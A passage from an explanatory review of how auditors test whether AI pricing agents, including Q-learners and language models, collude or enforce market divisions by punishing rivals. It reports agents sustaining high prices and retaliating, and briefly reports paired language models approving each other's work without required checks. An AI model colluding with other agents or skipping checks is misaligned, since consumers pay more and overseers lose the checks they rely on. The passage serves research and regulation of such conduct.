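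They also use three kinds of control. Placebos are agents that have no reason to collude, such as a trader with no rival or a seller told that only the current round counts. If a placebo behaves like the other agents, fear of later punishment can't explain that behavior. Changes of scale multiply every cost and price by the same factor, such as ten. This leaves any true equilibrium in the same relative position, so an agent whose relative price shifts is probably following a rule about particular numbers. Known punishers are used to check whether the audit can detect punishment. One model instructed to punish responded to a price cut with a cut 1.72 times as large, and the original cut lost money.

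The placebos weakened earlier evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues had inferred punishment partly from LLM sellers' tendency to follow a rival's last price. When Tran and Yu repeated that experiment with the model gpt-oss-20b, the tendency was three times as strong (0.21, compared with 0.07) in sellers that cared only about the current round and so had no reason to punish.

The audit can miss punishment when agents cannot see who cheated. Traders instructed to punish cheating did not reliably respond to it when they saw only the total of everyone's orders, and they often punished when nobody had cheated. This should matter less for two firms that have divided their products completely, since each firm can detect cheating from any sale the other makes of a product outside its share.

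### What the audit found

Q-learning sellers answered a price cut with 1.3 times the cut, and the seller that had cheated lost money.

Tran and Yu got a very different result with two Q-learners in a trading game. Each trader privately learned what an asset was worth and placed orders. Large orders moved the price against both traders, so they would earn the most in total by holding back. They did so, going 86 percent of the way from competition to a cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to trade more aggressively, its rival did not react, and the forced trader gained 23 percent of a round's competitive profit.

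The learners' restraint came from a learning error. Random price movements sometimes made a large order look bad, and the learners then stopped trying it. Learners that ignored the future held back even more, so fear of retaliation cannot explain the restraint. Learners that updated the values of all their options, including those they had not chosen, traded at about the competitive level.

Tran and Yu also trained small language models by reinforcement learning. The table shows results from the first run of each kind, with the trained seller paired with a copy of itself. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and the monopoly price 1.93. Profits and gains are multiples of one round's competitive profit.

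| Seller trained against | Price | Profit | Rival's response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copied its last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercut it | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The first seller learned always to charge cost plus 0.50, ignoring its rival. It kept that markup even when all the money in the market was worth a tenth as much and the markup should have been about 4.73.

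The second and third sellers charged the same price and earned almost the same profit, but for different reasons. The second stopped cutting its price because it had learned that a rival would match its cuts. That rival never cut first, so the second seller never learned to respond to a cut. Two copies of the second seller would both be deterred from cutting, even though neither would punish the other for doing so.

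The third seller had learned to match its rival's price cuts because doing so was profitable in the next round. When it competed with a copy of itself, this matching enforced the high price, although nobody had trained it to protect one. When Tran and Yu put the second and third sellers in one market, the two sellers again charged the same price. The audit correctly showed that only the third would respond to a cut.

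The enforcement was weak. Only four of the nine sellers trained in this way made a 10 percent cut unprofitable for a copy of themselves, and two of those four did so only narrowly. In the run shown in the table, cuts of up to 5 percent were still profitable. A price war would have stopped the undercutting rival for ten rounds and earned the seller more than matching did, but each seller tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to a cut, and none learned to use it. Sellers in a divided market might likewise never learn to retaliate by entering a rival's market if they never try it.

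Tran and Yu prompted nine language models to set prices, without training them, and only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10 percent cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Some other models mentioned them in up to 16 percent of responses but never retaliated. This is another reason to be cautious about the notes in which Lin and colleagues' sellers mentioned retaliation.

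### Did the Q-learners really punish?

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that Q-learning sellers only appear to punish price cuts. A seller that cut its price for one round usually lost money (in 92 percent of pairs). But when they forced a seller to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival usually cut its own price just as it would after an undercut. Tran and Yu found both patterns too, so the two studies suggest that these sellers react to any unexpected price.

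Prices also returned to their old level after a forced cut. This does not show why prices had moved, or that the sellers punish and then forgive, because in 914 of 1,024 pairs the sellers' rules led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from every possible starting point. Even pairs with random rules returned 70 percent of the time.

Most of the sellers had also missed a more profitable plan against their own partner. Even after all of the partner's reactions, the best plan would have raised profits by 17.5 percent on average. So the partner's response made a single price cut unprofitable, but a well-planned series of price changes would still have been profitable.

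Tran and Yu call a response enforcement if it makes the tested deviation unprofitable, whatever rule produces it, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso require it to make every deviation unprofitable. Tran and Yu's standard is enough to predict what happens after one particular trespass. The stricter standard is better for deciding whether fear could keep a division in place, since a clever trespasser would choose the most profitable plan. An auditor can calculate that plan for a small table of prices, but usually not for a language model.

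*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) studied learning agents that bid in simulated power markets and forced one agent to deviate. In two of three selected cases, the others temporarily bid lower and the deviating agent earned less. In one of these two cases, some of the others reacted strongly and another hardly reacted at all. One firm may therefore do most of the enforcing in a market with several firms, so tests need to measure every firm's response.

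*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes a way to audit for collusion without knowing demand or competitive prices. The method maps how trained sellers move from one set of prices to the next, then checks whether most routes back to the usual prices pass through a few low-price states. This pattern could show an auditor where to look, but the auditor would still have to check that cheating is unprofitable.

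### A trespass test for two products

No published study appears to have run a forced-deviation test on a division of products, so the test below is a proposal. It uses the earlier two-product example, in which each firm makes 60 units of the product that costs it 40 and none of the one that costs it 50. Both products sell for 70.

In the copy, the auditor forces firm 1 to sell 20 units of B for one round while it produces its usual 60 units of A. Firm 1 again gains 200, so neither lower ability nor crowding can fully explain why it had stayed out of B.

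If firm 1's cost for B were 70, it would lose money on those units, which would suggest that ability keeps the division in place. If firm 2 were already making 80 units of B, firm 1 would gain nothing from making 20 units, which would suggest that crowding does. But firm 1 could still earn a little from 10 units, so the auditor should also test the most profitable amount.

When the trespass pays at first, the auditor looks at what firm 2 does in the next round. The table assumes that firm 1 then goes back to making only A, firm 2 responds for one round, and the discount factor is 0.95.

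| Firm 2's output in the next round | Firm 1's total gain | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of B | +200 | No enforcement, so habit or a fear learned elsewhere |
| 50 of B | +200 | Firm 2 makes room for a rival that it expects to stay |
| 80 of B | +200 | Firm 2 defends B, but too late to hurt a firm that has left |
| 60 of B and 20 of A | −370 | Enforcement |

Firm 2 can't punish a one-round trespass by flooding its own market, although a seller in a price war can punish a rival by cutting its own price. Making 80 units of B would leave firm 1 with no profit on 20 units if it stayed, but would not take back the 200 it had already gained. To offset that gain, firm 2 has to enter A, where its 20 units lower the price from 70 to 60 and reduce firm 1's profit by 600, or 570 when discounted back one round.

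Firm 2 also earns 200 in that round by entering A, so it may not be trying to punish anyone. But if it stays out of A in the undisturbed original and enters only in the copy, the trespass must have triggered its entry. This response is enough to deter firm 1 if firm 1 can foresee it.

The auditor would need several controls:

- Make a harmless change, such as having firm 1 produce 50 units of A instead of 60. If firm 2 also enters A after this, it is reacting to any surprise and not specifically to trespass.
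- Instruct firm 2 to enter A after any trespass, and check that the test detects it.
- Measure output in units a tenth the size, so that 60 becomes 600. A firm that still makes 60 is following a number.
- Force some trespasses to last five rounds, since a firm may ignore a brief one. Tran and Yu note that their one-round test would miss a rival that punishes only persistent cheating.

With language models, the auditor would also have to repeat each test many times, because their answers vary.

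### Changing the partner, the memory or the incentive

The auditor can also change one of the agents' circumstances, such as their partner, and see whether the division survives. Suppose both products cost both firms 50 a unit. In one market, firm 1 makes A and firm 2 makes B, and in another they do the reverse. If the auditor pairs firm 1 from the first market with firm 2 from the second, both make 50 units of A and nobody makes B. The price of A falls to 50, so the firms earn nothing.

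Firms that avoid crowding should soon separate again, because the first to move to B can earn 1,250 per round. Firms that follow fixed habits would stay where they are. The test works less well when costs differ, because every market may have divided the same way.

Deshpande and Jacobson paired a language model with different rivals in a one-product market. The model gradually learned to make the competitive choice against a rival that always did so. The price also ended up close to the competitive level when the rival chose the most profitable response each time. It stayed higher when both firms were language models. The high price therefore depended on both firms. However, the firms faced these rivals from the start, so there was no settled arrangement to disrupt.

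Another test is to erase the agents' memory. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of language models that had begun to approve each other's work without the required checks. The pairs stopped doing this when both models lost their memory. Ending the reward or replacing one partner often did not change how the remaining agent behaved.

Testing this with Lin and colleagues' sellers would require deleting both their notes and the record of past rounds. If costs alone explain the division, each seller should soon return to the product that costs it less. If costs are equal and the sellers sometimes swap products after the deletion, the old division depended on their shared history.

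Changing an agent's incentive can show whether its behavior depends on future profit. Tran and Yu restored one of GPT-5.2's cartel-like sessions, with the same prices and notes, but told the model to maximize only the current round's profit. Although its notes still included a rule to match price cuts, the model lowered its price by only 0.40 times the size of a rival's cut, about what a seller concerned only with current profit would do.

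In a divided market, the same instruction should lead a deterred firm to start selling its rival's product at once for the extra 200, but a firm that stays out from habit might still not enter. The auditor should also reword the instruction without changing its meaning, to rule out an effect of wording alone.

### When nobody enforces the division

The economist Joseph Harrington defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for lowering prices. Two deterred sellers who would never punish each other are not colluding under this definition, however much they charge. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) adopts the definition and argues that algorithms can produce high prices that competition policy may be unable to prevent.

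The opposing view, which *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* attributes to Abada and colleagues, is that high prices harm consumers whatever strategies produce them. In the two-product example, buyers keep only 67 percent of the surplus they would have under competition, whether the firms stay apart out of habit or fear. *Learning to Charge More* adds that sellers can keep prices high without punishment, so a test that looks only for punishment will miss some harmful cases.

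*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that, contrary to the usual view, high prices can last without threats even when no seller has failed to maximize profit. In the paper's model, one seller uses an algorithm that learns to earn at least as much as any fixed price would have earned. A second seller then chooses its prices with that algorithm in mind.

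Suppose a product costs nothing to make, a buyer will pay up to 100, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. The second seller picks randomly between 100 and 49, with equal probability, whatever its rival does. The first seller can charge 48 and always win, for an average of 48, or charge 99 and win half the time, for an average of 49.5, so it learns to charge 99. The second seller makes the other half of the sales at 49. Buyers pay 74 on average, though neither seller threatens the other. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that some such pairs of strategies are an equilibrium, meaning neither seller could gain by switching to another algorithm.

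Harm is therefore a better reason to intervene than proof of enforcement. Enforcement does not always cause harm. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the armed agent drove others out but also preserved the only healthy patch. A regulator still needs to know what holds a division in place, because a remedy for one cause may not work on another.

Forcing firms to compete could raise costs if each is better at its own product. If the firms are instead avoiding crowded markets, the division may need no remedy, but someone should check that no product or customer is neglected.

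If habit keeps the firms apart, a regulator could require them to make their algorithms try other markets or retrain them with new partners. A single change of partner might not be enough, since sellers that keep learning can rebuild high prices.

Another remedy is to restrict the kind of algorithm sellers use. Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, study learners that almost never choose an action if some other action has done better in nearly every round so far. They prove that two such sellers end up close to competitive prices in a standard one-product market. In the two-product example, firm 1 would earn 200 more in every round by entering B with 20 units than by staying out, so a learner of this kind could not stay out for good. But it also couldn't give up profit now for a larger gain later, though firms often have good reason to. Arunachaleswaran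 and colleagues show that restricting only one seller's algorithm may not keep prices down.

If firms enforce the division by retaliating against entry, a regulator can try to stop the retaliation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes a method called CURB that targets the threat of punishment. CURB would probably do little about a division between two firms that are deterred from entering each other's territory but never retaliate. Those firms would have to learn that entering is now safe, for example by training with rivals that do not retaliate.
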